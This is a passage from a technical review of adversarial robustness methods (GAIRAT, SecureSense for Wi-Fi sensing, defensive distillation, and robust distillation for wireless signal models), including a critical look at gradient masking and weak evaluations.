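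*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes how GAIRAT measures an example's distance from the boundary as the smallest number of PGD steps needed to change its predicted label. An example's weight never increases as this number grows, and the weights are scaled to average 1. For example, if three recordings change label after one, five and ten steps and have raw weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, their scaled weights are about 1.88, 0.94 and 0.19. All weights stay at 1 early in training, because the distances mean little before the network has learned the task.

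GAIRAT gives examples near the decision boundary more weight in training, to raise robustness without losing clean accuracy. Balaji and colleagues' method instead reduces the perturbation these examples have to withstand, to raise clean accuracy without losing much robustness. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang, Ye and colleagues found that weakening the attack on the most vulnerable images hardly changed the final robustness, which supports using smaller perturbations.

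### How GAIRAT's robustness shrank

GAIRAT was very robust to PGD, the attack used in its training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that part of this robustness came from gradient masking, which hides the gradients an attack needs without moving the decision boundary farther from the inputs. Ordinary PGD still ran normally, so the masking was hard to notice until the attacker multiplied the logits by a constant α before softmax and then ran PGD.

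Multiplying the logits by a positive constant α does not change which one is largest, so the network's predictions stay the same, but the gradient changes. In a ten-class example, the correct class has a logit of 0.3, the closest wrong class has 0.2 and the other eight have 0. Without scaling, the closest wrong class has 13% of the total probability of the wrong classes, barely more than an equal share of 11%. The gradient then points towards all nine wrong classes at once, which is an inefficient way to reach any of them. Scaling raises the closest wrong class's share to 48% with α = 10 and almost 100% with α = 100, so the attack concentrates on that class.

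*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test with α at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The robust accuracy of GAIRAT and of MAIL, another weighting method, tended to fall as α rose. This fits the example, in which the gaps between logits are too small for ordinary PGD to use well. Very large gaps can also weaken the gradient, but if that were the cause, a smaller α would help the attacker.

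Even logit scaling does not find the worst perturbation. SOVR, the method proposed in the 2022 paper, had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than under scaled PGD at any of the four values. According to the paper, earlier methods had inflated results because their designers had worked to improve robustness against PGD, as AutoAttack was still new.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* acknowledges that GAIRAT "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks" and suggests including more attacks in training. That would help against attacks the designer knows about, but GAIRAT would still choose its weights by using PGD to measure how vulnerable each example is. An example on which PGD makes slow progress gets a low weight, even if another attack could easily change the model's prediction.

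### Selective training for Wi-Fi

In December 2024, Pan, Zhou, Gong and Fang published SAT, a selective method for Wi-Fi models, in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing*. The name is easy to misread because *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* and other image papers use "SAT" for standard adversarial training, which selective methods try to improve on.

The image results suggest that any selective method tested on Wi-Fi data should be compared with standard adversarial training at several perturbation limits, to show that selection does better than lowering the limit for every recording. They also suggest testing the method with an attack that the selection rule did not use. If PGD is used both to select the training recordings and to measure robustness, the measurement can miss errors in the selection.

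### SecureSense and its attacks

*SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) keeps the perturbation strength the same for all recordings and changes the loss instead. The attacker tampers with CSI on the sensing device or in transit to a cloud server, so all the attacks are digital.

They collected the data with two TP-Link routers, using three pairs of antennas and 114 subcarriers. Each recording has 500 time points and so contains 171,000 amplitudes, almost ten times as many as a sign-language gesture in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. One dataset has 400 recordings of each of six activities (running, walking, falling, boxing, circling the arms and cleaning the floor). The other, for identifying people by their gait, has 60 recordings of each of 12 people. The classifier is a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

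The Gaussian attack adds random noise scaled by a factor τ and requires no knowledge of the model. The FGSM attack changes each amplitude by ε. Yang and colleagues also propose a "bimodal" attack that applies FGSM and then adds Gaussian noise.

A computed perturbation harms their undefended activity model much more than random noise does. The model's accuracy is 93.6% under Gaussian noise at τ = 0.3 and 4.5% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, well below the 16.7% it would get by guessing. The two perturbations have the same average power if the noise has unit variance before scaling.

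Yang and colleagues give τ and ε in the units of the input and do not convert them to a PSR. For inputs standardised to zero mean and unit variance, FGSM at ε = 0.3 would give a PSR of 0.09, or about −10 dB, and Gaussian noise at τ = 2.0 would have four times the power of the signal.

### Why not simply add adversarial examples?

Yang and colleagues give three reasons for not simply adding perturbed recordings to the training data. A defender does not know which values of τ and ε an attacker will use, and training on the whole range takes a long time. The losses on clean and perturbed recordings can also conflict, causing the model to underfit the original task unless the defender carefully tunes their weights. Finally, in their experiments, ordinary adversarial training remained weak against the combined attack and against attacks on a single antenna.

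The second reason is consistent with the collapse of the sign-language recogniser under strong adversarial training. The first reason is less specific to the method, since ordinary adversarial training can also use a random attack strength for each batch. SecureSense itself needs a range of strengths to train on.

Yang and colleagues considered comparing every pair of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another distribution q:

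D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

They rejected comparing every pair of predictions because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of attack types, which makes training slow and unstable. With four attack types, there are ten pairs, but comparing each prediction with the average prediction needs only five terms. SecureSense uses only two attack types, so both approaches need three terms, and any benefit in these experiments must come from the averaging rather than from having fewer terms.

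### The consistency loss

For each clean recording, SecureSense generates one Gaussian and one FGSM version. The network gives a list of probabilities for each of the three, and their average is

p̄ = (p_clean + p_Gauss + p_FGSM) / 3

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the mean KL divergence from this average:

L_JS = [D(p_clean‖p̄) + D(p_Gauss‖p̄) + D(p_FGSM‖p̄)] / 3

The full loss is L_CE + L_JS, where L_CE is the usual loss on the clean recording, −log p_y. Only L_CE uses the correct label. L_JS is zero when all three predictions agree, even on a wrong label, so training needs both terms.

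A case with one clean and one attacked prediction shows how the terms behave. Suppose a recording shows a fall, and the network can answer only "falling" or "walking". It gives the clean recording probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an attack changes them to 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.6 and 0.4. The two divergences from it are

D(p_clean‖p̄) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

D(p_attack‖p̄) = 0.3 · log(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) = 0.184

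L_JS is their mean, 0.205. Adding the clean loss, −log 0.9 = 0.105, gives a total of 0.310. Ordinary adversarial training would instead use −log 0.3 = 1.204 for the attacked recording, giving a total of 1.309.

The difference grows with attack strength. In the table below, "pull" is the size of the gradient that raises the logit for "falling" on the attacked recording.

| | Attack leaves "falling" at 0.3 | Attack leaves "falling" at 0.001 |
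|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on the attacked recording | 1.20 | 6.91 |
| JS loss | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Pull from the ordinary loss | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Pull from the JS loss | 0.13 | 0.003 |

The ordinary loss has no upper limit, but the JS loss cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69) for two predictions, or log 3 (about 1.10) for the three predictions in SecureSense. This helps to explain why training converges more easily. With the loss that Yin and colleagues used, a strong attack could give an accurate but fragile network a higher loss than a network that gives every recording the same answer. With SecureSense, a network that is always right on clean recordings has a loss of at most 1.10, however badly it does under attack, which is lower than the loss of log 6 (about 1.79) for a network that gives all six activities equal probability.

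But because the JS loss is bounded, it does little to correct an attacked prediction that is confidently wrong, as the last row of the table shows. Training can also reduce the disagreement by making the clean prediction less confident, since the average depends on both predictions. The clean loss penalises this but does not rule it out.

Like SecureSense, TRADES compares the clean and attacked outputs. TRADES searches for the perturbation that makes them differ most, whereas SecureSense takes one FGSM step that increases the classification loss. How strongly SecureSense's training shifts the decision boundary therefore depends on how well that single step finds perturbations to which the network is vulnerable.

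Each round of the published algorithm begins with an ordinary update on the clean recordings. The program then computes the FGSM and Gaussian versions using the updated weights and makes a second update with the full loss. Training takes around three times as long as usual, but the finished network runs as fast as an undefended one.

### Activity recognition results

Yang and colleagues compared SecureSense with four variants of adversarial training and three other defences. MagNet moves suspicious inputs closer to normal data. Defense-GAN removes adversarial changes using a generative network trained on clean data. Collaborative multi-task training (CMT) trains the classifier with pairs of labels. The table shows accuracy on clean recordings and under selected attacks, including the strongest of each type.

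| Method | Clean | Gaussian, τ = 2.0 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Combined, highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.6% | 51.9% | 35.6% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training: clean + Gaussian | 93.9% | 92.4% | 28.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Adversarial training: clean + FGSM | 98.1% | 44.3% | 93.9% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial training: Gaussian + FGSM | 91.7% | 93.9% | 86.7% | 61.7% | 66.3% |
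| Adversarial training: all three | 95.8% | 79.5% | 55.7% | 29.5% | 57.2% |
| MagNet | 96.7% | 92.4% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| CMT | 96.3% | 81.7% | 93.9% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Defense-GAN | 96.6% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 81.1% | 50.0% |
| SecureSense | 98.1% | 95.8% | 98.5% | 80.3% | 84.5% |

SecureSense clearly outperforms all four variants of adversarial training under strong FGSM attacks. The most informative comparison is with the variant trained on all three kinds of recording, because it uses the same kinds of data as SecureSense and differs mainly in the loss. At ε = 0.3, SecureSense reaches 80.3% accuracy with its consistency loss, while that variant reaches 29.5% without it.

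Defense-GAN comes much closer to SecureSense. Its accuracy averages 89.7% over all FGSM strengths, including zero, compared with 92.6% for SecureSense, and Defense-GAN is slightly ahead at the two highest strengths. SecureSense has a large lead only under the combined attack, where it averages 92.3% and Defense-GAN averages 81.3%.

SecureSense appears to avoid the trade-off seen in the sign-language experiment, since its clean accuracy of 98.1% is 1.5 points above the undefended model's. Both accuracies correspond to whole numbers of recordings out of 264, although the stated split of the dataset would leave 480 for testing. If the test set has 264 recordings, the improvement is only four recordings, which could easily be chance.

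Adversarial training on clean and FGSM recordings reaches the same 98.1%, so the consistency loss can't be the only reason for the result. The task is also much easier than recognising 276 signs, because it has six quite different activities and hundreds of recordings of each. The classes may therefore be far enough apart that the perturbations don't make them overlap, in which case perturbed copies act as extra training data without making the network give up useful information.

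### Gait identification results

Identifying people by their gait is harder than recognising activities because there are twice as many classes and far fewer recordings, and people's walks resemble one another. SecureSense still improves on the other methods, although strong attacks do more damage than in activity recognition.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian, τ = 2.0 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Combined, highest level |
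|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.2% | 66.3% | 43.6% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| Adversarial training: all three | 90.1% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 24.0% | 20.9% |
| SecureSense | 95.8% | 92.1% | 89.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% |

Clean accuracy rises by 4.6 points here. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to resist perturbations gives the network a better decision boundary. That is plausible because there are only about 48 training recordings per person, so extra variety should reduce overfitting. The additional clean update in each round could also contribute, and they report no experiment that separates its effect from that of the consistency loss.

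At ε = 0.3, SecureSense raises identification accuracy from 4.6% to 62.6%, but it still misidentifies more than a third of people. An access-control system with that error rate would be unusable during an attack.

### Problems in the comparison

Several figures for the competing methods look wrong. MagNet's accuracy on activities rises from 46.2% to 65.5% when the strength of FGSM increases from ε = 0.2 to 0.25. Its results at the two highest attack strengths are also identical to those of adversarial training on Gaussian and FGSM recordings. A copying error would explain both, so the margin over MagNet is uncertain.

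The labels of the adversarial training variants may be mixed up too. In the gait experiment, the model supposedly trained on clean and Gaussian recordings scores 11.4% under the strongest Gaussian noise, compared with 66.3% for the undefended model. Yang and colleagues conclude that FGSM training helps against Gaussian noise, but that Gaussian training doesn't help against FGSM. The activity results contradict the first claim, since training on clean and FGSM recordings lowered accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise from 51.9% to 44.3%.

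SecureSense scores higher than every variant of adversarial training whatever the labels, so neither problem changes its ranking against them. However, the two problems make it risky to draw conclusions about which kind of adversarial example works best.

The combined attack is also less severe than Yang and colleagues claim. It leaves the undefended activity model with an average accuracy of 37%, compared with 34% under FGSM alone. In the gait experiment, the figures are 37% and 35.7%. Adding random noise to FGSM probably disrupts some of the alignment that makes the perturbation effective. The combined attack is not stronger in general, although it is more effective against some defences, including Defense-GAN.

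### Unknown strengths and single antennas

Yang and colleagues tested whether the defender needs to know the attack strength by drawing τ at random between 0 and 2 and ε between 0 and 0.3, with new values for every training epoch and every test. Over five runs of the activity experiment, SecureSense averaged 98.4% under Gaussian noise, 94.0% under FGSM and 92.8% under the combined attack. The best adversarial training variant for each attack reached 94.4%, 84.1% and 77.5%, respectively.

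The results hardly varied between runs. Under FGSM, for example, SecureSense stayed between 93.2% and 94.7%. This is good evidence that the method does not need the exact attack strength in advance. But the training and test strengths came from the same ranges, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles attacks outside those ranges.

Yang and colleagues also applied FGSM to only part of each gait recording. Perturbing a single subcarrier had almost no effect, even on the undefended model, whose accuracy stayed above 90%. Perturbing one antenna at ε = 0.3 lowered the undefended model's accuracy to 49.5%, compared with 68.5% for the adversarially trained model and 82.4% for SecureSense.

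The difference reflects how many input values the attacker can change. One antenna supplies a third of the input values, and one subcarrier supplies less than a hundredth. Using several antennas therefore gives some protection against an attacker who controls only one data stream, but none against malware that can edit the whole recording.

### What the tests leave open

All the gradient attacks in *SecureSense* use a single FGSM step. Yang and colleagues did not run PGD, DeepFool or any other iterative attack, and they did not design an attack to target their own defence. They present the combined attack as an unknown type, but it is the sum of the two perturbations used in training. Their conclusion that SecureSense is "robust to complicated real-world attacks" goes well beyond this evidence.

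Iterative attacks could reduce SecureSense's accuracy considerably. The FGSM-trained sign-language recogniser resisted FGSM but not DeepFool. SecureSense uses a different loss, so it may not suffer the same drop, but it trains with the same one-step attack. Its accuracy under weak attacks gives little reassurance. It labels 98.9% of activities correctly under FGSM at ε = 0.05, compared with 98.1% without an attack. An attacker could always leave the recording unchanged, so the worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than 98.1%.

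An adaptive test would be easy to run, because SecureSense adds nothing at prediction time that blocks gradients. The attacker could take many PGD steps from several random starting points and try different values of α. Logit scaling is especially relevant because the consistency loss can reduce the network's confidence and so shrink the gaps between logits. Ordinary PGD appears to have overestimated GAIRAT's robustness when those gaps were small.

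Gopalakrishnan and Hailes complain that results from *SecureSense* and other early Wi-Fi studies are hard to compare because the studies differ so much in set-up, model size and assumptions about the attacker. Shahriar and colleagues list poor generalisation to unseen attacks among the usual weaknesses of adversarial training, but SecureSense has not been tested for this.

Selection and consistency could be combined, since selection changes how much each recording contributes and consistency changes what the network learns from it. A trainer might use smaller perturbations for ambiguous gestures and still apply the JS loss to all of them. The CIFAR-10 experiments give a reason to spare the most vulnerable examples, but they concern photographs. *SecureSense* provides direct Wi-Fi evidence that a consistency loss trains more reliably than a sum of ordinary losses and produces models that better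 withstand random noise and one-step attacks.

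## Defensive distillation and why its protection can be illusory

Adversarial training is slow because the trainer has to attack the network at every update, and it lowered the clean accuracy of the sign-language recogniser. Defensive distillation, by contrast, needs no adversarial examples, only a second round of ordinary training. In early experiments on images, it stopped nearly every attack with little effect on clean accuracy, but stronger attacks later succeeded on every image tested. Wireless researchers were still proposing the method in 2022, based on tests much like the early ones.

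### From compression to defence

Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation to compress a large network, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. The student learns from the teacher's output probabilities instead of the correct labels. Probabilities of 0.80 for falling, 0.15 for sitting down and 0.05 for walking show which activities look alike, which the label "falling" alone does not.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, since they no longer wanted a smaller network, and used a softmax with a temperature T:

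pₐ = e^(ℓₐ/T) / Σₖ e^(ℓₖ/T)

Here ℓₐ is the logit of class a. A temperature of 1 gives the usual softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the teacher on the correct labels at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on the training inputs at the same temperature and store its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train the student on the soft labels, still at that temperature.
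4. Set the temperature to 1 and deploy the student.

Training takes about twice as long as usual, and the deployed network runs at its normal speed.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the student from fitting the training data too tightly. They also calculated how much a small change in input value xⱼ moves the probability of class i:

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ/T) · Σₗ pₗ · (∂ℓᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂ℓₗ/∂xⱼ)

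If the logits stay the same, a higher T makes this smaller, so the network is less sensitive to its input. But step 4 sets T back to 1. Their intuition was that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity, although they acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis. The argument also assumes fixed logits, although training can make them larger.

### The original results

For their experiments, Papernot and colleagues used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. As Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, JSMA calculates how each input value affects each output and selects values that raise the target class while lowering the others. The attacker tried to turn each of 100 test images into all nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. The success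 rates over these 900 attempts were:

| Training temperature | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

On the digits, the attacker succeeded in four of 900 attempts at a temperature of 100. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset, and at a temperature of 20 it rose slightly on CIFAR-10. In a follow-up report, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel found that the defence also withstood FGSM.

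The 2015 paper presents the smaller gradients as evidence that the network had become less sensitive. Distillation at a temperature of 100 increased the number of CIFAR-10 test images with a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Gradients this small stop an attack that relies on them, but the drop is far too large to reflect a similar change in how much perturbation the network can tolerate.

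### How the gradient vanishes

A classifier with two answers, "falling" and "walking", shows what happens. Suppose the teacher, at a temperature of 20, gives a recording of a fall a probability of 0.9933 for falling and 0.0067 for walking. To match these soft labels, the student needs a difference of 5 between its logits after dividing them by 20. Its actual logits must therefore differ by 100. When the developer sets the temperature to 1, the probability of walking drops to

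1 / (1 + e¹⁰⁰) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

An ordinary network trained at a temperature of 1 would need a logit gap of only 5 to give the original probabilities. Suppose a one-unit perturbation in the worst direction lowers this gap by 2.5. The distilled network's logits are 20 times larger, so the same perturbation lowers its gap of 100 by 50, and both networks change their answer after two units.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network at temperature 1 |
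|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 5 | 100 |
| Fall in the gap per unit of perturbation | 2.5 | 50 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 2 units | 2 units |
| Probability of walking | 0.0067 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Size of the loss gradient | 0.017 | 2 × 10⁻⁴², or zero after rounding |

Most neural networks use 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds the probability of falling to exactly 1, so the loss gradient for the falling logit is zero. For the walking logit, the gradient equals the probability of walking, 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. This is below about 10⁻³⁸, the smallest size that 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision, and many systems replace such small numbers with zero to save time. If the gap between the logits exceeds about 104, the walking gradient rounds to zero even on hardware that keeps these numbers.

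An attacker who follows the loss gradient then has no direction to move in. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it can still take a full step when the gradient is tiny, but it can't move an input value whose gradient is exactly zero. The fall is still two units from the decision boundary. Close to that boundary, the distilled network's probabilities change 20 times faster than the ordinary network's, although the defence was meant to make them smoother.

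Measurements support this account. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the ten logits in networks trained on handwritten digits. The total averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. Distillation had made the logits about 83 times larger, which offset most of the division by 100 during training.

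### Restoring the gradient

One remedy is to divide the logits by the training temperature before computing the gradient. In the example, this reduces the logit gap from 100 to 5 and brings the loss gradient back to 0.017. Logit scaling also exposed GAIRAT's weakness, but there the logit gaps were too small for ordinary PGD rather than too large, as they are in distilled models.

Carlini and Wagner added this division to JSMA, along with a different rule for choosing pixels. The original attack succeeded 0.45% of the time against a network distilled at a temperature of 100. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, although they caution that they tuned it for distilled networks.

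A more general solution is to leave softmax out of the attack. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner search for a small perturbation that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with f = max( max_(i≠t) ℓᵢ − ℓₜ, −κ )

where t is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the perturbation small. The function f measures how far the target's logit is below the highest of the others, and the constant c sets its weight. A value of κ above zero makes the attack continue until the target leads by that margin. In the two-class example, f starts at 100 and falls by 50 per unit of perturbation. Its gradient comes directly from the logits, so a probability that has rounded to 1 has no effect on it.

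With κ at zero, this attack and two variants for other distance measures succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. A perturbation of any size counted as success, so the average size is more informative. The table gives this average for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and measure of distance | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
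| Digits, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| Digits, length of the perturbation | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Digits, largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, length of the perturbation | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to any pixel | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. Their results support this better for the MNIST digits than for the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the attacker changed only slightly more pixels but needed perturbations nearly twice as large in the L2 and L∞ norms. Even so, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by only about 0.011, which nobody would notice. Distillation may have moved the decision boundary a little, but not nearly enough to explain the originally reported fall in attack success from 88% to 5%.

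They also repeated the temperature experiment on the digits, and JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose. For their own attack, the correlation between temperature and average perturbation length was −0.05, or practically none, so raising the temperature had not made the network harder to fool.

Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM effective again, and they could not explain why. Rounding may therefore not be the only reason the older attacks fail, although better attacks could still reach the decision boundary.

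### Gradient masking

Masking a network's gradients protects it only from attackers who need those gradients. An attacker can instead compute a perturbation on an ordinary network and use it against the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner found that perturbations transferred more reliably when the target class led by a wider margin, κ, on the first network. Nearly all of them transferred between two ordinary digit-recognition networks at a κ of about 20, while transfer to a distilled network required 40. Distillation therefore made this attack somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

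In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accept that attackers can evade the original method. They identify gradient masking and transferability as its two failure modes and propose a variant that addresses both and, like the original, doesn't require generating adversarial examples. They also point out that other defences mask gradients. Later attacks on other published defences confirmed that the problem was common, and several defences that had seemed to resist strong iterative attacks failed completely once the attacker worked around the masking.

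Two comparisons can reveal whether an attack's result overstates a network's robustness. A larger perturbation budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a well-run attack should never do less damage as its budget grows. An iterative attack can include the single FGSM step among its candidates, so it should do at least as much damage as FGSM. If either expectation fails, the attack has missed more damaging perturbations, and the network is less robust than the result suggests.

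### Distillation for networks without a softmax

In 2022, two overlapping teams applied distillation to neural networks used for mobile communication, not for recognising people or activities. Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues studied a network that helps a base station aim its signal at a user (*The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation*). Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues studied one that estimates how the radio channel has distorted a signal (*Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation*).

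Both are regression models, which output real numbers instead of choosing among classes, so they have no class probabilities for a temperature to soften. Both papers give the softmax formula with its temperature, but they measure mean squared error, and the layer table for the channel estimator lists three convolutional layers and no softmax. Without the softmax, defensive distillation reverts to its original form, in which a smaller student learns to reproduce a large teacher's predictions. The student in these studies also learns from the true values.

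The worked example therefore doesn't carry over. For a single output ŷ and true value y, the gradient of the squared error is

∂(ŷ − y)²/∂x = 2(ŷ − y) · ∂ŷ/∂x

This gradient is zero if the prediction is exactly right or if the output does not change with the input, but there is no softmax to saturate. Both papers still attribute the protection to distillation "lowering" or "decreasing" gradients to zero, as it can in a classifier. If distillation were doing that here, it would be a reason to distrust the tests.

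### Beam prediction

A base station with many antennas directs its signal by adjusting what each antenna transmits. Kuzlu and colleagues studied a network that predicts these settings from pilot signals, which are known sequences sent by the user's device. Their data come from DeepMIMO, a generator that traces simulated radio paths through a virtual environment. The data cover an outdoor street scene at 60 GHz with 54,300 users, a conference room at 60 GHz with 7,260 users, and another room at 2.5 GHz with 12,060 users. The 2.5 GHz frequency is well below the millimetre-wave range named in the paper's title.

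They attacked the network with FGSM, PGD, MIM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. At the largest budget, ε = 0.9, the undefended network's error reached about 0.5 outdoors and 0.2 indoors. They tested the defences only up to ε = 0.10 and did not relate ε to signal power.

The paper compares distillation with adversarial retraining. The retraining program goes through every combination of attack and budget, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the clean data, and continues training on both with the correct outputs. The tests use the same four attacks, so they measure how well the network resists attacks it was trained on.

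In the 2.5 GHz room, the mean squared errors were:

| Attack and budget | Undefended | Retrained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 0.00060 | 0.00014 | 0.00258 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 0.00282 | 0.00143 | 0.00258 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.00111 | 0.00027 | 0.00258 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 0.00266 | 0.00103 | 0.00255 |
| PGD, ε = 0.08 | 0.00514 | 0.00240 | 0.00259 |
| PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.00679 | 0.00332 | 0.00265 |

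Retraining at least halves the error in nearly every row. The distilled network's error is almost the same under every attack. Under the weakest FGSM attack, it is more than four times the undefended network's error and about 19 times the retrained network's. The distilled network seems to be worse at predicting beams in this room, with or without an attack. A network that predicted the same average beam for every user would also have a constant error, whatever the attack.

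The distilled model's error falls slightly when the PGD budget rises from ε = 0.03 to 0.05. The larger budget still allows the smaller perturbation, so PGD was not finding the worst case. In Kuzlu and colleagues' results for this room, distillation has a lower error than retraining only at ε = 0.10, and not under FGSM. At 0.08, retraining has the lower error under all four attacks, although they write that distillation protects better from 0.08 upwards.

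The 60 GHz results are more favourable. Under BIM at ε = 0.10, distillation lowers the error from 0.0119 to 0.0056 outdoors and from 0.0051 to 0.0038 in the conference room, and it reportedly also beats retraining in both scenes. In the conference room, however, the distilled network has a slightly larger error than the undefended one under FGSM at budgets of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10. Kuzlu and colleagues conclude that distillation is more resilient to stronger attacks, but this pattern could equally arise because distillation interferes with BIM's iterations.

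### Channel estimation

The channel estimator outputs the same kind of information that Wi-Fi sensing uses as input, but here the receiver uses it to decode data. Catak and colleagues generated 256 examples with MATLAB's 5G Toolbox, each covering 612 subcarriers and 14 time slots for a single antenna, and kept 20% for testing. The teacher has 23,533 parameters. The undefended network and the student each have 6,977, so comparing those two is fair in that respect.

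Distillation did not harm accuracy on clean data here. The error was 0.0277 for the undefended network and 0.0256 for the student. Under attack, the difference was much larger:

| Budget ε | Undefended, FGSM | Undefended, BIM | Distilled, FGSM | Distilled, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0285 | 0.0285 | 0.0279 | 0.0282 |
| 0.5 | 0.0347 | 0.0368 | 0.0279 | 0.0292 |
| 1.0 | 0.0530 | 0.0730 | 0.0281 | 0.0292 |
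| 3.0 | 0.2345 | 0.3065 | 0.0301 | 0.0292 |

At the largest perturbation budget, BIM raises the undefended network's error elevenfold and the student's by only 5%. MIM and PGD give similar results.

The student's results show a sign of gradient masking. BIM, an iterative attack, should do more damage than the single-step FGSM. It does so against the undefended network, but at ε = 3.0 it does less damage than FGSM to the student. Its effect on the student also stops growing at ε = 0.5, even though the attacker's budget rises to six times that. BIM evidently stopped making progress, so 0.0292 is not the worst error an attacker could cause.

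That does not prove that all the protection is false. FGSM takes a full-sized step for any nonzero gradient, however small, yet it also did little damage to the student. The student may be less sensitive, or FGSM's gradient may point in an unhelpful direction. Testing the student on perturbations computed on the undefended network would help to separate these explanations. If those perturbations raised the student's error well above 0.0301, its apparent robustness would be largely an artefact of the attacks.

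Catak and colleagues did not report this test, and neither study describes an attack adapted to the distilled network. The channel-estimation study includes an attack named after Carlini and Wagner, but their original attack uses a classifier's logits, which this network does not have. The study's version raised even the undefended network's error only from 0.0283 to 0.0298, so surviving it is weak evidence of robustness.

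### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation can also transfer robustness from an adversarially trained teacher to a student, usually a smaller model. The student usually trains on perturbed inputs too. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) reports that recent research attributes the robustness itself to adversarial training and treats distillation as an efficient way to transfer it.

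The student's loss typically includes the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes adversarially robust distillation, which includes adversarial examples in this comparison. *DARD* (2025) describes the general aim as teaching the student to match the teacher on both clean and adversarial inputs. Some methods use two teachers, one trained normally and one adversarially, to better balance clean and robust accuracy.

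Wireless researchers have tried this on communication signals. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacking and Defensing Modulation Recognition with Deep Learning*, trained networks to recognise which of ten modulation schemes a transmitter is using to encode data. Their dataset contains 1.2 million simulated signals. They trained a large teacher on clean signals and PGD examples, then trained a small student, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using the loss

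(1 − λ) · L(x, y) + λ · T² · L(x + δ, ỹ)

The first term uses clean signals with their correct labels. The second uses adversarial examples with a softened label ỹ, and λ sets the balance between the two. Most of the weight in ỹ stays on the correct class, and the teacher's output determines how the rest is divided among the wrong classes. For example, if the teacher gives the correct class 0.7 and two others 0.2 and 0.1, and the trainer sets aside a tenth of the label for wrong classes, the student's label becomes 0.9, 0.067 and 0.033. The student thus learns which schemes are easy to confuse under attack.

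The small network was tested at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, with a perturbation about 16.5 dB below the signal (a PSR of roughly 0.02). The paper's own "double-loop" attack restarts MIM several times with smaller and smaller steps.

| Training of the small network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Double-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training | 83.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
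| Adversarial training with distillation | 85.2% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 80.0% |

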